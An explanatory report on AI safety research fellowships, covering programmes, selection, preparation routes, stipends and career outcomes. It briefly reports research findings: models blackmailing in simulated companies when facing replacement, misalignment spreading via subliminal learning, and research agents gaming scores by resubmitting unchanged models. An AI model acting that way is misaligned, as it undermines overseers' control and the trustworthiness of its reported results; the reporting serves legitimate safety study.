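# AI safety research fellowships for engineers: recruitment, funding, selection, mentorship and career outcomes

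## What an AI safety research fellowship is and who runs one

An AI safety research fellowship is a fixed-term, funded placement in which someone with a technical background researches the safety of AI systems, supervised by a working researcher. Most placements last between ten weeks and five months. Fellows are usually new to the field, and organisers hope they will go on to full-time safety jobs. Two frontier laboratories (companies that train the most capable AI models) run well-known programmes: the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. Non-profits run two more, MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) and the Astra Fellowship, and draw supervisors from many employers.

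Technical AI safety researchers study whether AI systems will do what their developers intend, and how to limit the damage when a system does not. Much of this work is experimental. A researcher writes code that puts a language model in the same situation many times, varies one condition and measures how the output changes. Anthropic reports that one group of past fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When the scenario involved a model's replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several laboratories took harmful actions, including blackmail. Another group studied "subliminal learning". They had a model that favoured owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model also came to favour owls, but only when both models had the same base model. Misaligned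 behaviour spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data. Other fellows work on interpretability, which means tracing the computation inside a model, or on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check.

Much of the daily work is programming, but an able software engineer who applies directly for a research job can find it hard to show research ability. Employers want to know whether an applicant can choose a worthwhile question, design an experiment that could answer it and notice when a result is an artefact. A record of shipped software shows only part of that. Applicants usually prove the rest with research they have already done. To do that research, a newcomer needs a tractable question, an experienced critic, money for model access and several months free of other work, and few places offer all of this to someone without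 a research record. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for outsiders, opens with the complaint that most advice on entering the field assumes the reader is already a PhD student, a laboratory intern or someone with a referral.

Anthropic gave much the same reason for starting its programme, writing in its first announcement that many talented engineers and researchers were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. Its staff had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and top venues had published many of them. The fellowship gave such collaborations their first standing application process, with a deadline and a fixed term.

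### From recruitment to a job

The case for a fellowship depends on five steps all working: the programme recruits people, selects among them, supervises those it admits, gets them to produce public work, and helps place them in jobs. Even excellent supervision adds little to the field if the fellows would have found safety jobs anyway, and a good paper won't help a fellow much if nobody is hiring.

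Programmes try to recruit people without a conventional research record. Anthropic's first announcement was aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals, and Anthropic still doesn't require a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers. This makes selection harder, because programmes have to predict research ability in people who have done little research. The call for applications to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes a typical sequence of an initial screening, a coding test with a referral check, work tests (timed tasks that resemble the job) and an interview.

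Most of the vocabulary of supervision comes from MATS. A cohort is the group of fellows who start together. Applicants to MATS first choose one or more tracks, which are broad research areas. The autumn 2026 programme has seven, including Empirical, Theory, Systems Security and Policy & Governance. Those who advance then apply to streams within a track. A stream is a mentor or small team of mentors with a research agenda and a say in which fellows to take, and MATS compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Constellation, the Berkeley non-profit behind Astra, uses "stream" for what MATS calls a track. Older material and some current mentor descriptions use "scholar" where MATS now uses "fellow".

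The mentor is the working researcher who directs the project. At MATS, a fellow can expect at least an hour a week with the mentor, and messages in between. Each fellow also has a research manager, a programme employee who helps with planning, pace and obstacles but does not set the direction of the research. MATS says research managers may also offer productivity coaching, career advice and help with conference submissions. This division of labour makes sense when mentors have full-time jobs elsewhere, because a mentor can redirect an experiment in an hour a week but will rarely notice in that time that a fellow is stuck.

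The fourth link is public work. OpenAI (2026) expects each fellow to finish with a substantial output "such as a paper, benchmark, or dataset". Anthropic at first wanted every fellow to write a paper as first or joint first author. It now refers more loosely to public outputs, and reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship. That is short of the original aim, though the count may well include recent fellows whose papers are still in progress.

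Publication lets employers who have never met a fellow read the fellow's research. The research can also be useful in itself. According to Anthropic, one fellow's method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples became a key component of the protections on its more dangerous models. Fellowships therefore produce both research and trained researchers, and a programme can do well at one and badly at the other.

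The last stage is placement, which happens in several ways. Sometimes the mentor's organisation hires the fellow. Anthropic says over 35% of its past fellows joined the company full-time. Constellation has a team that helps fellows find jobs, and it also advises those who want to start something of their own. In a testimonial on Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean say the programme started the collaboration that led to the *AI 2027* scenario and to their organisation, the AI Futures Project.

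Before looking for a job, some fellows do an extension, a further period of funded research after the main programme. At MATS, it lasts six to twelve months. MATS reported in January 2026 that about three-quarters of its fellows continue into the extension, and it accounts for roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend there. Although fellows initially commit to only twelve weeks, most therefore do nine to fifteen months of supervised research. Comparisons of publications or jobs between MATS and a four-month fellowship need to account for this extra time.

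### Courses, internships, doctorates and grants

Fellowships include some teaching, usually workshops and seminars, but unlike students on a course, fellows spend most of the week on a question nobody has answered yet. In its guide for applicants, MATS discourages people who mainly want structured coursework or a credential from applying.

A fellowship is harder to distinguish from an internship, especially when a laboratory hosts it. An intern is an employee who works on the firm's problems with the firm's systems. Anthropic stated at the outset that fellows would not be its employees, and its job listing says that they will "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public APIs. OpenAI gives its fellows API credits but no access to internal systems. These limits make the work easier to publish and easier for outsiders to repeat, but they prevent fellows from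 studying some questions, including most that require access to the internals of an unreleased model. The laboratory still chooses the mentors, sets the research priorities and hires some of the fellows afterwards, so its fellowship resembles a long job interview in many ways.

An AI safety research fellowship lasts months, whereas a doctorate takes years and ends with a degree. Fellows and doctoral students both depend on one supervisor, whose interests and availability shape the whole experience. Because a fellowship is much shorter, a mid-career engineer can use it to try research and lose little if they find after three months that it does not suit them.

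An independent grant pays a person to carry out their own proposal, mostly without supervision. This works for a researcher who already knows which question to pursue and how. A newcomer usually knows neither, so a fellowship adds a mentor, a research manager and colleagues in the same office to help.

### Four kinds of programme

A fellowship run by an AI company draws its mentors from that company and ties the research to its agenda. At Anthropic, staff pitch project ideas, which fellows choose from and shape, and the company asks that the questions fit its overall research priorities. OpenAI's priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, privacy-preserving methods, the oversight of AI agents and misuse in high-severity domains. Its fellows may work remotely or from Constellation's building in Berkeley.

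Non-profit programmes with many mentors offer more variety in research directions and eventual employers. MATS has worked with more than 100 mentors from laboratories, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and small research groups such as Redwood Research and METR. Its projects range from neural-network theory to stockpiling protective equipment against engineered pathogens. Astra is a more compact programme that runs for five months in person, with separate tracks for empirical research and for strategy and governance. MATS and Constellation also provide office space, research managers and a social life, which a small research group would struggle to organise for two or three fellows.

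These two kinds overlap. Some mentors on Constellation's list, including those from Anthropic and OpenAI, take part through their own employer's safety fellowship, which is run in collaboration with Constellation. Anthropic also has a stream within MATS, where candidates submit one application to be considered by all of its mentors there. An engineer who hopes to work with an Anthropic researcher can therefore apply through at least two programs.

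LASR Labs in London organises fellows into small teams, each of which takes one project from conception to publication in 13 weeks. cleverhack describes LASR's focus as concrete threat models and the risk of losing control of AI systems. Teams suit people with uneven skills, since a strong programmer can work beside someone who knows the literature. The drawback is that employers later have to work out who did what on a paper with several names on it.

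The remaining programmes are preparatory or part-time, and many are not fellowships in the strict sense. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches engineers the technical skills that research programmes expect. Applicants need Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability. The curriculum is public, so those who don't get a place can work through it alone. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs people with mentors for part-time, remote projects that can fit around a job or a degree. Engineers who are unsure about research can use either programme to test their interest before deciding whether to resign.

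The word "fellow" has spread beyond safety. A September notice from USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, lists five tracks in Anthropic's programme: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Only the first two carry a safety or security label. Anthropic has also advertised STEM Fellows and Conceptual Reasoning Fellows for January 2027. According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, these posts require doctoral-level expertise, and the work is to test and improve how the company's Claude models reason in the fellow's discipline. A count of "Anthropic fellows" can therefore include people who do no safety research.

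### Dates and sizes

Laboratories used mentored placements to bring in outsiders before any of the four main programmes existed. OpenAI ran Scholars and Fellows schemes from at least 2018, then replaced them with a six-month salaried residency whose first cohort began in April 2022. OpenAI reported that by then the earlier schemes had produced more than 20 full-time hires in three years, or one in six of its technical staff. Those schemes were for AI research in general, but they show that placements can lead to jobs at a fast-growing laboratory.

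MATS has run since late 2021. It counted over 500 researchers in January 2026 and over 630 by August. Its 2026–27 calendar has three cohorts, in summer, autumn and winter.

Anthropic's programme started smaller and grew faster. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the company announced it in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The first cohort began in March 2025. Anthropic has since cut the term to four months and taken in more than 200 fellows.

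OpenAI announced its pilot fellowship on 6 April 2026 without giving a cohort size. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that the announcement came hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reporting that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI created the programme in response to the article, since arranging a host, a calendar and an application form takes more than a few hours. OpenAI may still have timed the announcement to follow the article.

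| Programme | Length | Cohorts in late 2026 and 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Next start January 2027 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | OpenAI |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, then an optional 6 to 12 months | 28 September to 4 December 2026; next start 19 January 2027 | MATS; cleverhack |
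| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | September 2026 to February 2027 | Constellation |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Winter 2027; June to September 2027 | cleverhack |
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks | 5 October to 6 November 2026 | cleverhack |

The newest additions are for senior people. In August 2026 MATS opened a residency of 6 to 24 months, with up to 30 places a year, for researchers who have a substantial body of work and want to pursue their own agenda. The Anthropic Residency followed in the autumn; Jobmeerkat's copy of the London job posting, *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), is dated 28 October. The residency offers placements of six weeks, three months or six months to professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers, and applications close on 22 November 2026. MATS expects a research record or its equivalent, whereas Anthropic asks for a history of leading ambitious technical work.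 Anthropic does not require a background in machine learning and gives residents time to study it after they arrive.

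## Which engineers to recruit and how they prepare

AI safety employers turn away many capable junior applicants because they have too few senior researchers to supervise them. MATS reached this conclusion after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so even a well-funded team cannot add junior posts quickly and instead looks for people who can work almost unsupervised from the start. A few larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal rules on headcount stopped them.

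John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews for MATS, describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations, runs a fellowship and asked for donations in the same post, so its remark that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring deserves some caution. The complaint about supervision is harder to dismiss, because the problem also limits how many of its own fellows MATS can place.

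When supervisors have little time, hiring the wrong person is a serious mistake. Interviewees put far more weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, than on credentials, interviews or even publications. An engineer from another industry may have excellent references from people whom no safety researcher knows. A few months under a mentor whom employers know gives that engineer a reference they can judge, which may be as useful as anything the fellowship teaches.

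### What engineers bring and what they lack

Interviewees considered research taste the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. They meant the ability to pick a promising question, cut it down to a feasible project and decide what to do next without constant guidance. They also reported gaps in engineering. Candidates need to navigate large production codebases, coordinate with other teams and judge whether code has to last for years or only for one experiment.

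A software engineer with several years in industry often has these engineering skills already. MATS's earlier study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) by yams, Jones and colleagues, drew on 31 anonymous interviews and found that virtually every role at a frontier laboratory had a very high bar for software development. Reliable code matters in research because a bug in an evaluation can produce an error that is mistaken for a finding. Speed matters too, since an engineer who can automate hundreds of experiments will answer more questions in four months than someone who launches each one by hand.

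Engineers usually have less practice at deciding what a result means. When a payment system fails, customers complain, but an experiment can measure the wrong thing without anyone pointing it out. For example, a newly trained model that tells fewer lies on a test may have become more honest, or it may refuse to answer more often. An experienced researcher would anticipate this and count the refusals. Writing the paper is another skill, because the author has to show a sceptical reader which explanations the experiment ruled out.

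*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 forum guide, divides the work similarly. It describes two common types of fellow: scientists from other fields who need to learn engineering, and engineers who need to learn research. It estimates that over 80% of full-time technical safety researchers do empirical work, so most of the field is open to people who are good at building and running experiments.

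Constellation reports a different shortage, of strong strategic thinking and "high agency", meaning that a person takes charge of a vague problem and sees it through. It says the organisations it hosts consistently ask for both, and that even graduates of established safety programmes often fall short of what a full-time role requires. These claims come from an advertisement for a fellowship stream meant to teach those two traits, and Constellation did not say how many organisations it had asked. Still, they fit what MATS heard about employers wanting people who need little supervision.

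Some experienced engineers may not need research training. Frontier laboratories also employ people to put safety methods into production, where a change that reduces harmful outputs must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS, this work requires senior engineering skills, cannot be studied outside a laboratory and goes mainly to existing staff. A fellowship is therefore a poor route into it. An engineer who wants to do this work would probably do better to join a laboratory in an ordinary engineering job and transfer later.

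The organisations MATS interviewed suggested six ways to prepare candidates better:

- Observe candidates for longer, in realistic conditions, before hiring them. Three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.
- Run four-week work trials purely for assessment. An employer could screen four to five times as many people, at the cost of research output.
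- Have each mentor write a structured evaluation of the departing fellow, covering taste, speed, communication and independence.
- Give technical fellows a shared computing cluster and a large codebase in which to practise working with other engineers.
- Place governance fellows inside congressional offices, agencies, think tanks or similar bodies.
- Teach fellows the wider strategic picture, including forecasting, the economics of computing power and the threats that each research agenda addresses.

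A programme could use a short trial to find promising people and a long placement to develop them, although MATS acknowledges that longer observation and four-week trials look incompatible. Practice on a production codebase is harder to arrange. Anthropic and OpenAI keep fellows largely or wholly off their internal systems, so fellows there cannot practise on the codebases they would later work on.

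### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

yams and colleagues sorted safety researchers into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link experiments to theory and sometimes open a new line of research. Iterators run many experiments quickly and let each result guide the next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating. The types are loose, and experienced researchers often combine them.

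Most software engineers who move into safety research fit the iterator type. Iterators had almost always proved themselves in another field first, often as fast, productive engineers. Employers wanted this type most in 2024, particularly frontier labs with long backlogs of experiments. Iterators hired from outside the field could still need six months or more of extra training, which is longer than most fellowships.

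An engineering manager may fit better as an amplifier. In 2024, organisations with 10 to 30 staff preferred amplifiers to iterators because their founders could no longer manage everyone. A fellowship that recruits only for coding speed will miss such people, who could take some work off senior researchers.

Few organisations wanted connectors in 2024, since most small groups already had a founder with a research agenda and needed people to carry it out. By late 2025, iterators were still in demand, but most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. In a reply to a reader, Teichman wrote that laboratories now want iterators with "extreme research taste", or a mixture of iterator and connector. He also said that MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings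 had held up.

This forecast may not be a good reason for an engineer to become a connector. Connectors take a long time to produce useful work, and in 2024 the field already seemed to have more inexperienced connectors than it could employ. An engineer who starts as an iterator can contribute early while developing taste.

### Stated requirements and the people admitted

None of the four main programmes requires a doctorate. Their published requirements are otherwise less alike than this suggests.

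| Programme | What it asks for | What it treats as optional or secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fluent Python; full-time availability for four months | A PhD, machine-learning experience, published papers |
| OpenAI | Research ability, technical judgement and execution; references | Specific credentials |
| MATS | Familiarity with AI risk; evidence of research or relevant skill; credible references | Career stage: fellows range from undergraduates to senior professionals |
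| Astra, empirical stream | Strong Python; basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety; at least two references | Previous AI safety experience |

Anthropic has the lowest formal requirements. An engineer who writes good Python can apply without having trained a model, although Anthropic said in its January 2026 job posting that strong candidates may have research experience, familiarity with language models or open-source contributions. OpenAI welcomes applicants from social science, cybersecurity, privacy research and human-computer interaction as well as computer science. It prioritises research ability over credentials, but engineers must still demonstrate that ability. Constellation warns that some Astra mentors prefer fellows with advanced knowledge of machine learning and safety, so meeting the programme's minimum requirements may not be enough for a particular mentor.

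The little that programmes publish about successful applicants suggests that competition makes admission much harder than the formal requirements imply. Anthropic says it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, and MATS lists early-career engineers, technical leads, undergraduates and doctoral students among the people it has admitted, but neither says how many came from each group. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* suggests, on what it calls anecdotal evidence, that the median person admitted to a full-time fellowship has at least one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or something equivalent. If this is right, many of the people Anthropic admits may have published papers even though it says they are not required.

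In 2024, when the MATS research phase lasted only ten weeks, yams and colleagues at MATS wrote that choosing applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch. A programme that selects this way can be flexible about credentials, but it has little to offer a beginner.

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a bootcamp, publishes better figures. Its fifth and sixth runs had a total of 55 in-person participants. Eighteen held or were pursuing technical doctorates, and eleven, or one in five, had more than a year's professional experience as software engineers. Some participants may belong to both groups. These figures are for bootcamp participants rather than fellows, but they suggest that working engineers are still a minority among people preparing for this field. Programmes that want more of them may need to recruit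 outside universities and fit preparation around a job.

### Visas and location

Immigration rules exclude some engineers who meet every technical requirement. Anthropic cannot sponsor visas for fellows, who must have or obtain their own right to work full-time in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada and live in that country during the programme. They can use shared offices in Berkeley or London or, in some cases, work remotely within the three countries. The company sponsors visas for many permanent employees, so an engineer living elsewhere may be eligible for a permanent job there but not for the fellowship.

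Astra is more accessible to foreign applicants. Constellation supports the J-1 exchange-visitor visa and also takes students on F-1 visas if a university official approves them to work full-time under their university's practical-training rules. Fellows who already live in the UK can work at the London Initiative for Safe AI instead of in Berkeley. Constellation considers remote work only in rare cases.

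Many foreign software engineers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which ties them to the employer that sponsored it. They would usually need a different immigration status to leave that job for a fellowship, and they should find out whether they can get one before spending months preparing.

### Preparation, from the first evening to a first paper

Self-study costs least and is a sensible place to begin. BlueDot, a non-profit that teaches introductory AI safety, offers a five-day course on AI strategy and a six-day course on technical safety. These teach newcomers the vocabulary and introduce the main risks. Completing one is little evidence of ability, because admission is easy, but it does show that an applicant was interested in AI safety before applying for a fellowship. The next step is ARENA's public curriculum, which covers deep learning, transformers (the architecture behind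 current language models) and interpretability, with programming exercises throughout. Many fellowship mentors assume that their fellows know this material, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*.

Many people find the ARENA curriculum difficult to finish alone. TARA, a part-time course that teaches it on Saturdays, asked participants how likely they would have been to complete the material independently. The average answer was 41.8%, and nine of the 19 respondents said 30% or lower. These figures may be too low for other people, because those who join a structured course probably need structure more than most. Participants studied an average of just under three and a half hours a week outside the Saturday sessions, which most engineers could fit around a job.

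Apart Research runs online weekend hackathons of about three days, in which teams pick a safety question, run a small experiment and write it up. This is too short for a solid result, but it shows whether someone enjoys working on a problem with no specification. According to the roadmap, 5% to 20% of submissions reach a studio phase of four to six weeks, and 40% of those in the studio go on to a fellowship of four to six months. By those figures, between 2% and 8% of submissions lead to an Apart fellowship.

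ML4Good is a residential bootcamp of about nine days for people who have already taken a first step into the field, such as a BlueDot course. ARENA's in-person program is longer and harder than ML4Good, though its first week, a review of neural networks, is optional. Completing ARENA shows that an engineer can write and debug machine-learning code at the level a fellowship expects. It is weaker evidence of research ability, since participants mostly solve exercises set by others. Places are scarce, with 29 people attending in person in January 2026 and 26 that summer. Those cohorts rated their enjoyment at 9.7 and 8.8 out of 10, but these ratings don't measure how much they learned.

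SPAR's part-time projects usually last about three months and offer engineers their first sustained test of research. A good project leaves participants with a written result and a reference from someone who knows the field. Roughly 20% of people who applied to three to five SPAR projects got a place in autumn 2025, compared with about 5% of applicants to MATS in summer 2026. AI Safety Camp, MARS and Algoverse run similar part-time programmes. Algoverse's safety fellowship is free, but it charges tuition for a separate research programme.

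The last step is a public project that the engineer chooses and completes independently. They could reproduce a published experiment on a small open model, change one condition and report the results, including any that fail to replicate. BlueDot's 30-hour project sprint is a structured version. MATS accepts blog posts and open-source projects as evidence, as well as papers. An independent project shows more clearly than a course certificate or a team project that the engineer can choose a question and finish the work. It does not provide a reference, so it works best alongside SPAR or a similar programme.

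### An engineer with five years' experience

Suppose an engineer in Leeds has spent five years building payment systems. She writes Python every day, has never trained a model and has the right to work in the UK. She cannot afford to resign until she knows research suits her.

She meets Anthropic's formal requirements and could apply now. Applying early would take little effort, but she should not count on getting in, because she has no research to show and no referee whom a safety researcher would recognise. ARENA would be the fastest way for her to gain machine-learning experience, but she would need a month off work and would still have no research result.

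Her best first step is to join a hackathon and work through the opening ARENA exercises in the evenings. Within a few weeks she would know whether she likes open-ended problems and whether she can study without a class. If she enjoys the research but keeps falling behind on the exercises, she should look for a taught course such as TARA, or ask her employer for a month's leave and apply to the ARENA bootcamp. If the exercises go well, she can skip the bootcamp and apply to several SPAR projects at once.

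SPAR may reject her. If each round gave her an independent one-in-five chance, she would have about an even chance of getting at least one place in three rounds (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49). Her engineering record may improve those odds, and she can work on a small project of her own while she waits. Once she has one mentored result and one independent project, she could apply to the full-time fellowships with some confidence. The process could easily take a year, which is also the roadmap's estimate for a typical career change into the field.

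The order of preparation depends on the engineer's background. Someone who already trains language models for a living gains little from ARENA and should start with SPAR or a public project. A machine-learning researcher with several papers can apply to MATS or to permanent jobs straight away.

### How automation changes demand for junior engineers

The people MATS interviewed said AI coding tools were raising the bar for engineers. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code from an AI agent, but junior engineers often accept it, and the team has to rewrite it later. Interviewees expected demand for junior posts that consist mainly of technical execution to fall within two to five years, and thought research taste, strategic judgement and skill at directing AI systems would become more important. This favours engineers with five years' experience over new graduates, provided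 the experienced engineers have learned to recognise bad design and not only to write code quickly.

Research published since those interviews shows how much of the execution agents can already do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five agents to correct faults in small open models. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten faults, one at a time, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each agent read a survey of the literature, wrote up a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours in all. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

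(new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result)

Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, each given up to eight hours, proposed 30 methods covering seven of the ten faults. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and all had written a paper on at least one of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. At the rates Chen and colleagues give, eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model access, plus processor time, and produced roughly 150 scored methods.

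Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. That may reflect the scoring rule as much as the quality of the ideas, since a first attempt that missed one benchmark received no credit. Researchers at frontier laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better. Anthropic reads the result as support for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

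Chen and colleagues also started 30 agent runs from a human proposal and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, which is less reassuring for people who hope to contribute ideas. On deception, the best human and agent methods shared the central idea of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. Both also included control examples to stop the model from simply learning to contradict the user. Engineers come to a fellowship partly to learn how to design such controls.

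These results depend on someone having already built a good benchmark. The blog version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title narrows the claim with the word "well-characterized". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could produce convincing work on those tasks that contains systematic errors neither people nor other agents notice. The agents needed watching even on measurable tasks, where Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

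The study suggests that a fellow who mainly tries known methods on public benchmarks now competes with cheap AI agents. It does not show how many junior posts will disappear, because Chen and colleagues compared research proposals rather than employees and did not test what a junior engineer could achieve while directing a team of agents. Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow, and much of it was building and policing the system in which the agents ran, a task that suits a good engineer. The amount of research to be done is also not fixed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported that agents outperformed human researchers on another well-specified problem, yet they wrote that the field has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Cheaper experiments could therefore create more work for people who can choose experiments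 and check the results, but few junior engineers can do either without supervision, which is already in short supply.

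## Stipends, compute and working conditions

Anthropic pays its fellows more than twice as much per week as MATS. Anthropic (2026) advertised $3,850 a week for safety fellows starting in late September, whereas MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives $1,600 for the cohort starting in January 2027. MATS also provides housing, travel and weekday meals, which narrows the gap. Astra pays its September 2026 cohort $8,400 a month, or about $1,940 a week, according to Constellation's call for applications, *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*. Fellows also get a compute budget for commercial models and rented processors. MATS allows technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for this, slightly more than Anthropic or Astra.

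| | Anthropic | OpenAI | MATS | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | 7 July 2026 | 6 April 2026 | Winter 2027 cohort | September 2026 cohort |
| Length | 4 months | Just under 5 months | 12 weeks | 5 months |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week | Monthly; amount in the application form | $1,600 a week | $8,400 a month |
| Compute | About $15,000 a month | API credits; amount not announced | Up to $16,000 a month (technical) or $8,000 (non-technical) | About $15,000 a month (empirical fellows) |
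| Housing and meals | None listed | None listed | Housing; lunch and dinner on weekdays | Shared meals; no housing listed |
| Workplace | Berkeley or London; remote within the US, UK or Canada | Berkeley or remote | Berkeley or London; remote case by case | Berkeley; London for UK residents; remote in rare cases |
| Employment status | Not an Anthropic employee | External researcher | Recipient of a private grant | Not stated |
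| Source | Anthropic | OpenAI | MATS | Constellation |

OpenAI announced a monthly stipend but left the amount for the application form, so its pay cannot be compared with that of the other three.

MATS also quotes its stipend as $6,400 a month, but this counts only four weeks to the month. At $1,600 a week, the stipend is about $6,900 per calendar month. The housing is harder to value, but the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's summer fellowship near Harvard Square gives a rough guide. It has offered $8,000 for two months, with lunch and dinner, and either housing or up to $2,500 a month towards it. If MATS housing is also worth $2,500 a month, a MATS fellow receives the equivalent of about $9,400 a month, more than an Astra fellow who has to rent a room in Berkeley. LASR Labs in London reportedly pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, or about £1,150 a week, though applicants would need to confirm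 this with the programme.

### How the terms have changed

When Anthropic opened its programme in December 2024, it offered a stipend of $2,100 a week for six months. It also budgeted about $10,000 per fellow per month for a shared research fund, which covered compute and human data, such as answers from paid participants. By January 2026 the stipend had risen by 83% to $3,850 a week and the compute budget to about $15,000 a month, while the term had fallen to four months.

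The stipend may have gone up again. Anthropic advertises $4,615 a week for economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027. Its July posting for safety fellows still listed $3,850, and its announcement for the January safety cohort refers applicants to the job posting for the current figure.

Fellows outside the United States gain most from the new rates. The dollar stipend rose by 20%, while the British one rose from £2,310 to £3,440 and the Canadian one from C$4,300 to C$6,470, increases of about half. The new amounts are roughly equal in value. At the exchange rates they imply, the old terms paid a fellow in London or Toronto about a fifth less than one in Berkeley.

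MATS has changed its terms with each recent cohort. In summer 2026, it offered a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget for the 12 weeks. That autumn, it kept the weekly stipend about the same but raised the compute budget to $8,000 a month, about twice the summer rate. The winter maximum for technical fellows is double the autumn amount. Competition for the same applicants probably explains some of the increase in stipends. The larger compute budgets may reflect the growing use of AI agents in research, since agents can incur model access charges day and night.

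### The direct cost of one fellow

Seventeen weeks at $3,850 come to $65,450, and four months of compute add $60,000, so one Anthropic fellow costs about $125,000 before any spending on staff or office space. At the newer rate of $4,615, the total would be about $138,000. The same sum for other programmes gives:

| Programme | Stipend | Compute | Total | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first call (6 months) | $54,600 | $60,000 | $114,600 | $4,400 |
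| Anthropic, July 2026 (4 months) | $65,450 | $60,000 | $125,450 | $7,400 |
| Astra, empirical (5 months) | $42,000 | $75,000 | $117,000 | $5,400 |
| MATS, technical (12 weeks) | $19,200 | Up to $48,000 | Up to $67,200 | Up to $5,600 |

Anthropic's weekly cost per fellow rose by two-thirds, but it shortened the programme, which kept the direct cost of each fellow within 10% of the original figure. MATS has the lowest total, which excludes housing, meals and travel. Housing at $2,500 a month would add about $7,000. Compute figures are allowances, so a fellow who runs few experiments will cost less.

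Compute makes up nearly half of the total at Anthropic and well over half at Astra. Trimming stipends would therefore save a funder little, and might drive away applicants with families and mortgages. Raising an Astra fellow's stipend by a fifth would cost Constellation $8,400, about 7% of the direct cost.

An hour of mentoring a week for 17 weeks costs about $2,550 at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues used for safety researchers in their comparison with AI agents. A mentor who also reads drafts and answers messages might spend five hours a week, which would cost $12,750. These sums leave out the research or the help for junior colleagues that a scarce senior researcher could have provided in that time. A programme must also pay research managers, rent desks and assess applicants, which means paying to assess 20 people for every fellow if it admits one applicant in 20.

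### Leaving a salaried job

Over a full year, Anthropic's stipend of $3,850 a week would come to about $200,000, Astra's to about $101,000, and MATS's to $83,000 plus housing. Whether a fellowship means a pay cut depends on the engineer's salary and country.

An American engineer who earns $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month, would make about $6,600 more than her salary during four months at Anthropic. She would make $33,000 less during five months at Astra and about $22,000 less during 12 weeks at MATS. Free housing would offset little of that loss if she kept paying rent or a mortgage at home. These figures exclude bonuses, company shares and pension contributions, which can be a large part of an engineer's pay.

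Looking for a job after a fellowship can cost the engineer more than the fellowship itself. If she spends three months looking, she loses another $45,000 in salary whichever programme she attended, which would leave her about $38,000 behind after Anthropic, $67,000 after MATS and $78,000 after Astra. Fellows who receive an offer or an extension avoid some or all of this loss, but she can't count on either when she resigns. MATS pays $7,680 a month during its extension, 20% more than in the main programme.

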